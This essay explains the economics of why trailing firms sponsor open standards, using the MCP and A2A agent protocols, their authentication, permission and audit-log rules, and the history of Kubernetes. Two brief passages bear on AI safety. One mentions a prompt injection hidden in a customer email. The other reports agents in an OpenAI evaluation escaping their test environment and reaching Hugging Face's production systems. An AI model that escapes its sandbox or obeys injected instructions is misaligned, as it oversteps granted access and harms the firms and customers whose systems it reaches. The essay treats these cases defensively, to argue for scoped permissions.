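# Why Lagging Firms Sponsor Open Interoperability Standards, and What Becomes of Safety Controls for AI Agents

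## Agent protocols and the three safety controls

An interoperability standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together. For example, a browser can open a website built by someone else because both follow the same published rules for web pages. A standard is open when anyone may read and implement it without the sponsor's permission, although a few firms may still decide what it contains. The firms that pay to write and maintain one are often those that trail in the market it would open. Since November 2024, large technology companies have sponsored open standards for AI agents. These agents can move money and delete files, so what the standards require about identity, permission and record-keeping affects many people besides the sponsors.

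An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, with a language model choosing each action based on the result of the last. The model only produces text, so to look up an order or send a payment, other software has to turn that text into a request that a database or a bank's system will accept, then return the reply to the model. Developers used to write this software separately for each pairing of application and tool. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, complained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Ten applications that each use the same twenty tools need two hundred connectors if developers build them pair by pair. With a protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies, each application and each tool implements the format once, for a total of thirty implementations.

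Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. The application that the user sees is the host. It runs clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. Servers offer tools, which are functions such as "find order" or "issue refund" that the model can choose to call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these roles, makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and restricts servers to the information they need, which never includes the whole conversation. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits, but many of these come from automated builds, so the figure is not a count of users.

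Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), explains that MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardizes how an agent delegates work to another agent. The delegating agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, Google argues for a new protocol on the grounds that ordinary programming interfaces are rigid while agents are fluid. The practical point behind this sponsor's slogan is that a delegated job may run for hours, stop to ask a question and then resume. A2A gives the job an identifier and a set of defined states so that both agents can track it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organizations back A2A, whose first stable version came out in March 2026.

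Three controls largely determine how much harm a connected agent can do and whether anyone can find out afterwards. Authentication verifies who or what is making a request. Permission scoping limits what an authenticated agent may do, on which data and for how long. An audit log is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when, and on whose authority. None of them is much use alone, since an authenticated agent can do anything if its permissions aren't scoped, and a log can't reliably show who acted if agents aren't authenticated.

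### One refund, step by step

Suppose a support clerk at an online shop tells the company's AI assistant to refund the customer on order 4471, whose kettle arrived broken. The order came to $80. The shop uses an outside payment company, which offers its functions through an MCP server, and the shop's rules require a fraud check by a specialist firm before any refund.

Neither protocol is in use when the clerk gives the instruction. She has logged in to the host, so the host can tie the request to her. Her job allows her to approve refunds of up to $200, and scoping at this stage gives the agent that authority and no more while it works for her. The log entry records her name, the time and the wording of the instruction. If the shop instead gave the agent one powerful account of its own, a trainee with no authority over money could get a refund paid just by asking, and the payment company's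 records would show only that "the agent" had done it.

The agent now picks the refund tool, and the host's client sends a request to the payment company's server. If the server follows the access rules in the MCP specification, it rejects this request because no access token (a string of characters that stands for what a user has approved) is attached. The error it returns points the client to an authorization server, the system that handles logins and approvals, and should also list the permissions the call needs. The clerk logs in and approves, the authorization server issues a token, and the client repeats the request with the token attached. Most of this process comes from OAuth, the web's common framework for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a protected server to check that the token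 was issued for that server, so a token for the shop's calendar can't be used to move its money.

Without authentication, anyone who finds the server's address can order refunds. Without scoping, the token that lets the agent issue a refund may also let it change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Even an agent with no malicious intent might use that power if it misreads the clerk or follows an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a customer's email. With a narrow token, such a call fails with an error that identifies the missing permission, so the client can ask the clerk for it. The server can also pause mid-call to ask the clerk a question, such as whether to send $80 to the card that paid for the order. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this feature in the July 2026 release as a way to confirm with the user before a query deletes data.

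The payment server's log should include the clerk's identity, the tool, the amount and the time. Under the July 2026 revision, each web request includes the tool's name in its header, so a gateway between the two companies can record or block "issue refund" requests without reading the rest of the message. Without such a record, the shop could not trace four hundred unexplained refunds in a month's accounts to a person or an instruction.

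The payment server returns an identifier for a pending refund, and the agent starts the fraud check. It fetches the fraud firm's Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the firm's agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must authenticate. It obtains a credential, sends a message in plain English asking for a check on order 4471, and receives a Task, A2A's unit of work, which it tracks until the result arrives. Then it calls the payment tool again with the identifier and releases the $80.

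The two firms have to authenticate each other at this step. The fraud firm needs to know that the request comes from the shop, and the shop needs to know that the card belongs to the fraud firm. An impostor with a convincing card would collect customers' names, addresses and purchase histories, and could return a clean result for every order its accomplices placed. A2A lets firms sign their cards cryptographically to prevent this, but does not require it.

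Scoping also gets harder. The fraud agent needs this customer's past orders but not the rest of the customer database. If it lacks a permission, it can pause the Task and ask for authorization, and the shop's agent can pass that request to the clerk. A2A standardizes the pause, but AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the protocol does not define what the clerk's approval covers, how long it lasts or how she could withdraw it. She may believe she has approved one look-up when she has given standing access. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, also notes that an A2A message has no field naming the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. A gateway that can block "issue refund" by name in requests to the payment company therefore has no skill name to match in messages to the fraud firm.

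AGNTCY has an interest in stressing the gap, since its software aims to fill part of it, but it gives a useful example of what an agent with few restrictions may do. In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents with the legitimate objective of solving a security benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment. They gained internet access and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help. Narrow permissions would not have fixed the flaw, but they can limit what an agent can access with its credentials after it escapes. That claim is more modest than AGNTCY's and safer to make.

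By the end, the record of one $80 refund is split among three companies. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties to a typical MCP deployment as a user, a host, clients, servers, authorization servers and the systems behind them, and the fraud firm's agent adds another set. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for an auditable chain with one entry for every handoff between agents. If the fraud firm keeps no entry, the chain breaks there, and the shop cannot inspect the other firm's agent to fill the gap.

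### How a standard can treat a control

How much of this protection the protocols guarantee depends on their wording. Specifications show the force of a rule with capitalized keywords, whose usual meanings come from RFC 2119, a document internet engineers published in 1997. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and MAY a free choice. Specifications also separate the core, which every implementation shares, from extensions, which are optional. A standard can therefore treat a control in six ways, since each of the three keywords can apply in the core or in an extension.

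1. **Required in the core.** Every product that conforms has the control. Under A2A's specification a server MUST authenticate every incoming request against the requirements it has declared.
2. **Recommended.** A product can lack the control and still conform. A2A says that agents SHOULD provide audit trails for sensitive operations.
3. **Optional.** The standard describes the control and leaves the choice to the implementer. Authorization as a whole is OPTIONAL in MCP.
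4. **Moved to an extension.** The control has an official text, but outside the core. MCP treats Enterprise Managed Authorization, which lets an employer's own login system govern access, as an extension.
5. **Left to another standard.** The protocol points elsewhere. In July 2026 MCP deprecated its own Logging feature, and the announcement of the release candidate by Model Context Protocol directs developers who want structured records to OpenTelemetry, a separate standard for monitoring software.
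6. **Absent.** No text provides the control. A2A has no standard credential that is good for one Task only.

Some mandatory rules apply only if a server makes an optional choice, so a simple count of MUSTs is misleading. MCP requires a server to check whom a token is for, but only if the server has chosen to support authorization. A2A's authentication rule covers whatever authentication the server has declared, so on a natural reading a server that declares none has nothing to check. Controls also move between categories from one version to the next. An MCP server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions recommended this restriction but did not require it.

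Moving a control out of a protocol's core does not always weaken it. A2A's designers chose to rely on the security, monitoring and identity systems that companies already run, and its enterprise guide presents this as a way to build on existing investment and expertise. This is probably better for a bank with a mature login system. But for two small firms without such systems, leaving a control to another standard may mean having no control at all, and even two well-equipped firms may pick systems that do not work together.

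Developers can also leave out a control that a protocol firmly requires. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, reports that developers still widely omit two MCP requirements. The client must name the server for which it wants a token, a MUST since June 2025, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. WorkOS may overstate how common the omission is, since it would gain customers if developers worried about this. But the omission is easy to understand, because a refund goes through without either step and the developer sees no error. Sample code can also encourage developers to leave out controls. The JavaScript server in Ghumare's A2A guide, which the foundation that hosts the protocol published, runs with a setting named "noAuthentication". That is harmless in a demonstration on one machine, but it can do a good deal of harm if someone copies the line into a live service.

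Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 revision of the specification, states that MCP itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", which leaves consent and access controls to those who build the applications. The project does, however, test whether software does what the standard requires. Since the 2026 revision, a proposed change to the standard cannot become final until the project's conformance suite includes a matching scenario. The project scores its own official software kits against that suite, but a passing score does not show that the payment company in the example has switched the feature on.

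Each required control makes a protocol more work to adopt. The MCP maintainers report that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, while the first design principle in the protocol's architecture is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". A sponsor that needs adopters quickly has a reason to put few requirements in the core protocol. The shop, its customers and the payment company would all be safer if the core required more, but most of them will never attend a meeting about it. It therefore matters who decides what goes into these protocols and which of the three controls they keep as requirements.

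## Why a smaller firm gains from a shared standard

Most of the people who decide what goes into a protocol work for the firms that pay for it, so those firms' reasons for paying matter. The economics goes back to work in the 1980s on products such as the telephone, which is worth more to each user when more people have one. Economists call this a network effect. The effect can also be indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software and so becomes a better buy. If two firms make their products compatible, their users form one network, and each firm's customers can reach the other's installed base, meaning the users and products already committed to that firm's system. The firm with fewer users gains more from this, while the larger firm loses the selling point of having more users.

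Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled several firms whose products differ only in the size of their networks. A customer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is how much that customer likes the product for itself and *v*(*y*) is the value of belonging to a network of *y* people. Customers have to guess *y* before they buy, and Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which the guesses turn out right. The price that a firm can charge is then

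*p* = *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*

where *A* is the most that anyone would pay for the bare product and *z* is the number of units that all the firms sell between them. Every firm faces the same *A* and *z*, so a firm with a larger expected network can charge more, by exactly the extra value of that network. It also sells more. Profit in this model is the square of a firm's sales, so a firm with twice its rival's customers earns four times the profit. Nothing makes the larger firm's product better or cheaper to produce. It can dominate simply because customers expect it to.

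With full compatibility, *y* is the same for every firm. The price gap disappears, the firms sell equal amounts, and total sales are higher than they would be if any of the products stayed incompatible. The larger firm now has an equal share of a bigger market instead of a big share of a small one, which often leaves it worse off. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society as a whole would gain, while firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, in some cases even when society as a whole would lose. A lagging firm's support for an open standard is therefore poor evidence that the standard serves the public.

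### Eighty users against twenty

In a hypothetical market, the leader has 80 users, the laggard has 20, and 100 newcomers are about to choose between them. Each user that a product can reach is worth $0.10 to a newcomer. Each newcomer also brings the chosen firm $4 from a complement, a product that is worth more when another product becomes cheaper or more widely used, such as cloud computing that the firm sells alongside its software.

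The example assumes that existing users stay where they are. Each newcomer buys one product and judges a network only by its existing users. Supplying the software costs nothing, and prices can't go below zero, which rules out paying people to join. If newcomers find the two offers equally good, they split evenly, unless the leader charges more, in which case they all choose the leader.

When the products are incompatible, the leader's network is worth $8 to a newcomer and the laggard's is worth $2. Even if the laggard gives its product away, the leader can charge $6 and win everyone. The leader earns the $6 price plus another $4 from each of 100 newcomers, or $1,000, and the laggard earns nothing. When the products are compatible, both reach 100 users and are worth $10 to a newcomer. Neither firm can charge a premium, so competition pushes the price to zero. The newcomers split evenly, and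 each firm earns only the other $4 from each of its 50, or $200.

| | Leader earns | Laggard earns |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, with the complement | $1,000 | $0 |
| Compatible, with the complement | $200 | $200 |
| Incompatible, no complement | $600 | $0 |
| Compatible, no complement | $0 | $0 |

Without the complement, the laggard gains nothing from compatibility, because competition drives the price to zero and the 50 customers it wins bring in no money. Its gain depends just as much on prices being unable to fall below zero. If the firms could pay people to join, each would spend the whole $4 to attract customers, and the laggard would again end with nothing. An open standard is profitable for a lagging firm when it earns money in a market adjacent to the one it opens and rivals can't compete that money away. Software that firms already give away fits this description fairly well,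 since paying people to use it mostly attracts people who want the payment.

The leader in the example loses $800 from compatibility and the laggard gains only $200, so the laggard cannot buy the leader's consent. Katz and Shapiro distinguish two ways of reaching compatibility. Firms can jointly adopt a standard, which any firm that would have to adopt it can veto, or one firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, for instance, the computer maker Honeywell developed a program that let its machines run software written for IBM's. The laggard in the example would build an adapter if it cost less than $200, but it may need the leader's permission if patents are strict.

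A standard can also start without the leader. Suppose four laggards, each with 20 users, adopt a common standard. Their joint network has 80 users, the same as the leader's, so the leader loses its premium. The newcomers split evenly among the five firms, and each firm gains 20 users and earns $80. The standard now connects 160 users, against the leader's 100. When the next 100 newcomers arrive, the leader can't win any of them without joining, even at a price of zero, because the standard's network is worth $16 to each newcomer and the leader's is worth $10. If the leader joins, it gets a fifth of them and earns another $80. Katz and Shapiro prove a general version of the first step. They show that when groups of firms make their products compatible, the firms left out sell less, provided the market is not already too large relative to demand.

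Each laggard would prefer that another firm pay to write the standard. If one of the four earns $40 from each customer in its neighbouring business and the others earn $4, the standard is worth $800 to that firm in the first round and $80 to each of the rest. That firm has good reason to pay even if the others contribute nothing. This would explain why the sponsors of open standards are so often very large companies that trail in one market. Google's sponsorship of Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, is a well-known possible example.

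### How a leader resists

A leader can also agree to connect and then do it badly. Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, studied this possibility for internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller providers. In 1998 American and European regulators investigated a proposed merger between WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest backbones. They worried that the combined firm would let its links to rivals deteriorate. Crémer and colleagues extended the Katz and Shapiro model by giving each firm an installed base that cannot leave. The quality of service that a customer gets from a network is

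*s* = *v* × [own customers + θ × rival's customers]

where *v* measures how much people care about reaching others and θ runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). Both networks have to invest in the link, so the firm that wants the worse connection decides how good it will be.

Lowering θ has two effects on the larger network. Fewer newcomers join at all, because both networks have become less useful. But the larger network loses less, since its customers can already reach most people without the link, so it becomes more attractive relative to its rival. To see which effect is larger, take 80 and 20 existing customers and 100 potential newcomers, as before, but let newcomers join neither network. Set *v* at 0.25 and the cost of serving a customer at 0.5, on a scale where newcomers' liking for the service itself runs from 0 to 1. With a perfect link, the formulas give about 33 newcomers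 to each network. With no link, the larger network gets 40 and the smaller gets 10. A quarter of the newcomers who would have joined now stay out, yet the larger network's profit from newcomers rises by 44 percent, while the smaller network's falls by 91 percent.

With these values, the larger network gains from cutting the link only if it holds more than two-thirds of the installed base. Below that, it prefers a perfect connection. Crémer and colleagues prove more generally that the larger firm wants a worse connection than the smaller one does, and that its preferred quality falls as its lead grows. Four equal networks have no reason to degrade their links. If two of them merge, the new firm gains nothing by cutting off both remaining rivals, but it can profit by cutting off one and narrowing its link to the other, so that the other can't relay the first one's traffic.

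Crémer and colleagues disclose that they had advised GTE, which ran a competing backbone, on the merger. Their conclusion suited GTE, but readers can check the algebra. Economides (2005) argues that degrading connections between Internet backbones is very unlikely to be profitable, because protocols are public, entry is easy, growth is fast and customers connect to several networks at once. Crémer and colleagues maintain in the published version of their paper (2000) that their main results survive when customers use several networks. The disagreement is about how well the model's conditions fit the industry. If a public protocol prevents the leader from degrading the connection, a lagging firm has a reason to get one written early.

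*Avoiding market dominance* (Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington, 2009) models two firms that decide in every period, as customers come and go, whether to make their products compatible. Both must agree each time. Compatibility helps both firms by attracting people who would otherwise have bought neither product. It also gives the smaller firm part of the larger firm's advantage, an effect the economists call a business gift. The first effect is stronger when the firms' installed bases are close in size, so they agree, but the larger firm refuses when the bases are far apart. If the number of buyers is fixed, as in the example with the 100 newcomers, there is no new business to share and unequal firms never agree.

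In Chen and colleagues' numerical solution of the model, a small firm sometimes prices below cost, much like firms that give software away. A small firm with 4 customers charges 1.3 when its rival has 9 customers and 1.0 when its rival has 10. At 11, the rival starts to refuse compatibility, and the small firm cuts its price to −0.1 to win enough customers that the rival will agree again. In many simulated markets, this keeps the two firms roughly level for good. With strong network effects, however, the outcome depends on how often customers leave. The firms stay level when each customer has about an 8 percent chance of leaving in each period, but at 6 percent the market tips to one firm and the products generally stay incompatible. A laggard whose customers rarely leave should therefore not count on price cuts to restore compatibility.

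In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) describe how firms choose between fighting to establish their own standard and competing within a shared one. Rivals may disagree about which kind of competition they want. In the case Besen and Farrell call the "Pesky Little Brother", a small firm wants its products to be compatible with a big firm's, and the big firm doesn't. The big firm can assert its patents and copyrights, or change its technology so often that the small firm never quite catches up. When the firms are more evenly matched and both want a common standard, but each prefers its own, one can win over the other with concessions, such as cheap licences or a share in decisions about the standard's future. A sponsor that hands its protocol to a neutral foundation is offering its rivals a share in those decisions.

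*Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) reports that two big firms, IBM and the early data network Telenet, were reluctant to adopt a shared e-mail standard that would have let customers switch vendors.

### What the sponsor opens and what it keeps

The software developer Joel Spolsky popularized the point about complements in a 2002 essay, *Strategy Letter V*. Cheaper flights to Miami raise the demand for hotel rooms there, so a hotel owner would like flights to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky advised software companies to turn their complements into commodities, meaning products that many firms supply at little more than cost. He argued that IBM spent money on open-source software because it was increasingly a consulting business, and free software leaves customers with more money for consultants. His theory did not explain Sun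 Microsystems, which sold computers yet promoted Java, a programming language meant to let software run on anyone's computer. Spolsky thought Sun was making its own main product a commodity. Sun may have made a mistake, or it may have had reasons that the theory omits. Either way, the example is a reason for caution, because it would be easy to find a complement for any sponsor after the fact.

A sponsor that wants cheap complements should care about what the standard covers. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a survey of how industries arrive at common standards, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observe that firms typically prefer to standardize the components that complement their own technology and to leave room for differences where they have an advantage. They cite the networking start-up Ember, which allegedly joined several standards bodies to keep new standards away from its core product.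 Similarly, a cloud company would welcome a common format for the software that runs on its machines but would be less keen on one for moving a customer's data to another cloud.

Joel West's *How open is open enough?* (2003) is a study of Apple, IBM and Sun, each of which had built a proprietary system and then experimented with open source. West argues that opening a platform helps it spread but makes it harder for the sponsor to earn money from it, so firms look for a compromise. One method is to open some layers and keep others proprietary. Apple published the lower layer of its Mac operating system, called Darwin, but kept the graphical interface that people bought Macs for. Another method is to open the whole platform on terms that help customers but not competitors, for instance by letting customers read the code but not reuse it.

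Whatever the sponsor keeps gives it a control point, a way to steer the market after opening the standard. This can be a trademark, a certification scheme, a veto over changes or a service that most implementations need. The worked example doesn't explain how the laggard keeps its $200 once others copy the standard, but it can do so through control points. Because of control points, "open" can also describe quite different arrangements. Farrell and Simcoe note that users tend to call a platform open when they can move to a rival, while platform leaders tend to mean that outsiders may build on it.

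### Why security comes later

The late Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied the same economics to security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In a market with network effects, the first product to gain a large following may keep it, so a firm does well to ship early and fix the problems in later versions. It also has to win over the developers who write software for its platform, since users choose a platform for its software. Developers dislike security checks that get in their way, and they seldom pay when a user is robbed. A new platform therefore tends to have little security, and what it has tends to push the effort onto users rather than the developers the vendor is trying to attract. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), which Anderson wrote with Tyler Moore, adds that a vendor may later supply too much security, designed mainly to stop its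 customers from leaving.

A simple example shows why a standard may add safety checks only after it becomes popular. Suppose two new standards are equally useful, but one requires a login check that costs each developer $1 of work. Without the check, each connection costs other people, such as a shop's customers, an average of $3 in fraud. The check is worth having, but a developer who does not bear the $3 will choose the standard without it, so the safer standard gets no adopters. Once one of the standards has 100 users, however, joining it is worth $10 to a newcomer, while joining a new rival with no users is worth nothing, so the established standard can add the $1 check without losing anyone.

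A firm that controls its platform alone can impose a security check later. An open standard is harder to tighten, because products without the check are already in use and their makers have a say. Each maker compares its own cost with its own gain, as in Katz and Shapiro's account of how firms adopt a standard, and one that stands to lose can resist. The easy compromise is to describe the check in the standard but make it optional. Anderson wrote mainly about platforms with one owner, so his account fits protocols with many owners less exactly, but it suggests that their security will come late and may be recommended rather than required.

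Some security measures also have network effects. Anderson and Moore point out that secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems spread slowly because they do little for a firm until many others adopt them. SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers securely, spread quickly because a company benefits from using it internally. Controls on AI agents differ in the same way. A payment company that requires authentication is safer at once, whatever other companies do, but a record that follows a refund across three companies works only if all three keep it. Even among controls that arrive late, then, authentication should come before a shared audit log.

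### Objections to the theory

Leading firms also open their standards. Microsoft encouraged independent developers to write for Windows while Windows dominated desktop computing. The theory of complements explains this, since more software made Windows more valuable. Farrell and Simcoe call this vertical openness, which lets outsiders supply complements. Horizontal openness lets users of a rival platform use those complements as well. The models in which leaders resist compatibility are mostly about horizontal openness. MCP is horizontally open, because a tool built for one AI application also works with a competitor's, so a leader would be expected to dislike it.

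Even a market leader may gain from a shared standard. Katz and Shapiro found that a monopolist can earn less than it would with a competitor. Customers expect a monopolist to charge high prices, so they expect its network to stay small and will pay less to join. Inviting a rival in makes lower prices credible. This applies best to a young market, where most potential customers have not yet bought. A leader's support for an open standard therefore doesn't by itself refute the theory that lagging firms sponsor them.

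A sponsor may also just want its products to work with other people's. In a new market where no firm has much of an installed base, all firms gain from compatibility and there is no leader to undermine. A sponsor with this motive is hard to tell from a strategic laggard when it publishes a standard, since both will talk about openness. Their later behaviour should differ, though, because Crémer and colleagues' result implies that a strategic sponsor will lose interest in good connections as its share grows. A firm that simply wants things to work has no such reason to change. If a sponsor keeps widening the standard after it takes the lead, that is evidence against the strategic reading.

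Containers, browsers and mobile phones are familiar examples because their standards spread. If a dozen lagging firms published open standards that few others adopted, a history of the successes would make the strategy look much better than it is. The models don't correct for this, because they compare profits with and without compatibility and reveal little about how often a sponsor achieves it. Case histories can show that the mechanism exists, and perhaps how it works, but not that sponsoring a standard is usually worthwhile.

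Liebowitz and Margolis raise a more basic objection. They argue that economists have modelled network effects badly and that ownership and contracts can usually deal with them. The example partly supports them. Compatibility costs the leader $800 but is worth $200 to the laggard and $800 to the newcomers, each of whom gets a product worth $10 for free instead of paying $6 for one worth $8. If the newcomers pooled their money, they and the laggard could pay the leader to agree and still be better off. That would be difficult for a hundred strangers who have not bought anything yet, but a few large corporate customers might manage it. Farrell and Klemperer support the older view in their survey of the field. They conclude that incompatible competition is often more profitable even when it is inefficient, especially for dominant firms, and that firms probably seek incompatibility too often.

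### Four predictions

Taken together, these arguments make four predictions about the cases. Each could turn out to be wrong.

1. The sponsor trails in the layer that the standard opens and earns its money in a neighbouring one. A large company trails somewhere, so this means little unless the layer is fixed first, by asking what a customer could switch more easily once the standard exists. A sponsor that led in that layer, or had no business beside it, would count against the prediction.

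2. The leader joins late, after the standard has gathered enough users to hurt it. A leader that joined at the start, before losing any customers to the standard, would be a problem for the theory unless the market was so young that the lead meant little.

3. The sponsor keeps one or more control points. They may be hard to see in the licence, which is usually generous, and easier to see in a trademark agreement or in the list of people who can approve changes. If a sponsor gave up all of them while the standard was still succeeding, the wish for a working ecosystem would look like the better explanation.

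4. Security follows adoption. The first version should leave out or make optional the controls that cost developers effort, and stricter rules should appear once the standard is hard to abandon. Dates are a fair test of this, but an imperfect one, because people also learn about threats only after a system is in use. The telling case would be a risk that the designers knew about at launch and left for later. A standard that required costly controls from its first version and spread anyway would count against Anderson's account.

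## Containers: Google, Kubernetes and Amazon

A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs, so it runs the same way on a developer's laptop and on a rented server. Docker, a startup, made containers popular from 2013. A busy website may use hundreds of them across dozens of machines, and some program has to choose a machine for each container, restart the ones that crash and add copies when traffic rises. Engineers call this work orchestration. Google had been doing it internally for about ten years with a system named Borg. In June 2014 it released Kubernetes, an open-source orchestrator that others could run on their own machines. Kubernetes is a program rather than a written specification, but its interface works as an interoperability standard because products from many makers accept the same instructions.

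The interface sits above the cloud, meaning the computers that a firm such as Amazon rents out. Suppose an online shop rents from Amazon and wants three copies of its checkout program running at all times. If it uses Amazon's own orchestrator, its developers write that instruction in Amazon's format, and moving to another cloud means rewriting it and everything built around it. If it uses Kubernetes, the same file works on Google's machines, Microsoft's or the shop's own. If the rewriting would cost $50,000 and another cloud would save the shop $20,000 a year, the move takes two and a half years to pay for itself, and many managers wouldn't bother. If Kubernetes cuts the rewriting to $10,000, the move pays for itself in six months. The shop gains even if it stays, since Amazon now has more reason to match the lower price.

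Even with Kubernetes, the shop's databases, stored files and login rules may still depend on Amazon's services, and large amounts of data are slow and expensive to move. A firm that hopes to win Amazon's customers through Kubernetes is assuming that orchestration is a good part of what keeps them there.

### Why Google released it

Google trailed badly in the cloud. Synergy Research Group's *AWS Market Share Reaches Five-Year High Despite Microsoft Growth Surge* (2015) gives Amazon 28 percent of the 2014 market and Google 5 percent. The research firm Gartner counts a narrower market, mostly rented machines and storage, in which Google was further behind. Gartner (2017) covers 2015 and 2016, and Gartner (2018) covers 2017 and recounts 2016 under new categories.

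| Year | Counted by | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Synergy | 28% | 10% | 5% |
| 2015 | Gartner | 39.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 2016 | Gartner | 44.2% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| 2016, recounted | Gartner | 53.7% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| 2017 | Gartner | 51.8% | 13.3% | 3.3% |

Mirantis' *Can Google Android AWS?*, a post on a cloud software vendor's blog, argues that a firm with 2.3 percent of a commodity market benefits from spending money to destroy switching costs, while a firm with over 40 percent benefits from keeping them high. On this view, Google cared more about making all clouds interchangeable than about selling its own Kubernetes service. The post ends with the question of whether this is a conspiracy theory, which is fair because the argument rests on market shares and Google's later open-source projects, not on statements by Google's managers.

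The people who made Kubernetes describe its origins as less strategic. Three Google engineers and managers, Craig McLuckie, Joe Beda and Brendan Burns, proposed it in 2013. In *From Google to the world*, McLuckie (2016) recalls the meeting with Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure. The objection was that the team wanted to build a version of Borg for outsiders and give it away, when Borg was one of Google's most important competitive advantages and the company did not even discuss it in public. McLuckie had noticed that Google's cloud customers were paying for processors that sat mostly idle, a problem Borg had solved inside Google.

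Beda explains the choice of open source in Kubernetes Podcast's *Kubernetes Origins, with Joe Beda* (2018). Some colleagues wanted to sell access to Borg, and others wanted to release Borg itself. Borg was too entangled with the rest of Google's code to release, and its designers had planned for the number of teams at Google, not the number of companies that might rent access. The problem with a new proprietary service was that developers had been reluctant to write programs for one company's platform, and Google wanted them to change how they built software altogether.

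Google had also published research papers on the ideas behind MapReduce, its system for processing very large data sets. Outsiders used those ideas to build Hadoop, which became the basis of an industry. When Google wanted to sell Hadoop services, it could not easily fit Hadoop to its own systems, because Hadoop differed just enough from MapReduce. By sharing code this time, the team hoped to keep the outside version close to what Google knew how to run. Tim Hockin, another early engineer, told SiliconANGLE (2018) that the team warned its leaders that container management would happen "with us or without us".

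These recollections come from people whose careers Kubernetes made, and several appeared on Google's own blog or podcast, so they probably flatter the project. They don't really contradict Mirantis, though. If developers everywhere adopted Google's way of running software, Google's cloud would suit them better and Amazon's head start would count for less. The founders stress the change in habits, and Mirantis stresses the weaker lock-in that follows from it. McLuckie himself told *Fortune* in 2015 that Google wanted a solution with "no sense of lock-in", a goal that suited a company with a small cloud business.

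### The foundation and the name

Google at first kept control of Kubernetes after opening its code. According to theCUBE Research's *The Improbable Rise of Kubernetes to Become the Cloud OS*, early outside contributors had to sign terms that left Google free to do what it liked with the project. These terms were a problem because Google needed other firms to build on Kubernetes. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to large companies, had been about to choose a rival called Mesos for its own platform. Burns told GeekWire (2019) that software at this level needs many companies to commit heavily to it, and that putting Kubernetes in a foundation was critical to its success.

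On 21 July 2015, the day Kubernetes reached version 1.0, the Linux Foundation announced the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which later served as a model for the Agentic AI Foundation. Google gave it Kubernetes as a "seed technology" (CNCF, 2015). The 22 founding members included IBM, Intel, Red Hat, VMware and Docker. Darrow (2015), in *Surprise! Google gang backs Google’s take on container orchestration*, noted that Amazon and Microsoft were missing and that the press release named Kubernetes only in quotations from members. McLuckie told eWEEK that the plan was to transfer all copyright assignments to the Linux Foundation (*Foundation Launches to Unify Open-Source Cloud Efforts*).

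Day-to-day authority over the code moved more slowly. For the first few years, senior engineers who mostly agreed with each other settled matters informally. Burns told GeekWire that the project set up its governance "way too late", after a survey showed that people were enthusiastic but had no idea how anyone made decisions. Three of the seven people who drafted the rules worked for Google. The first full steering committee, in October 2017, had thirteen members. Four came from Google, and the rest came from Red Hat, Microsoft, Heptio, Huawei, Samsung and CoreOS. The project limits how many members may share an employer. Google kept a good deal of influence through its contributions to the project. Wong (2021), in *The past, present, and future of Kubernetes with Eric Brewer*, a Google post, counts over 680,000 of them since the foundation began.

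The Linux Foundation owns the Kubernetes name and uses it to keep the many versions compatible. Since late 2017, a vendor who wants to call a product something like "XYZ Kubernetes Service" has had to certify it. As CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* explains, the vendor runs a standard set of tests itself and submits the results for a reviewer to approve. According to Kubernetes (2017), the project's announcement of the programme, vendors must repeat the process every year. A working group of Kubernetes contributors decides what the tests cover, and the foundation's governing board, which oversees the trademark, authorizes the programme. Google has a say in both, but it can't withhold the name from a competitor.

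### Amazon joins

Amazon had launched its own container service in late 2014 and had little reason to help a rival's. Cloud Native Now's *AWS Wants More Influence Over Container Standards* describes Amazon as skittish about containers, because they make it easier to move work out of a cloud as well as into it. Even so, in a 2017 CNCF survey, 63 percent of respondents ran Kubernetes on machines rented from Amazon, up from 44 percent a year earlier.

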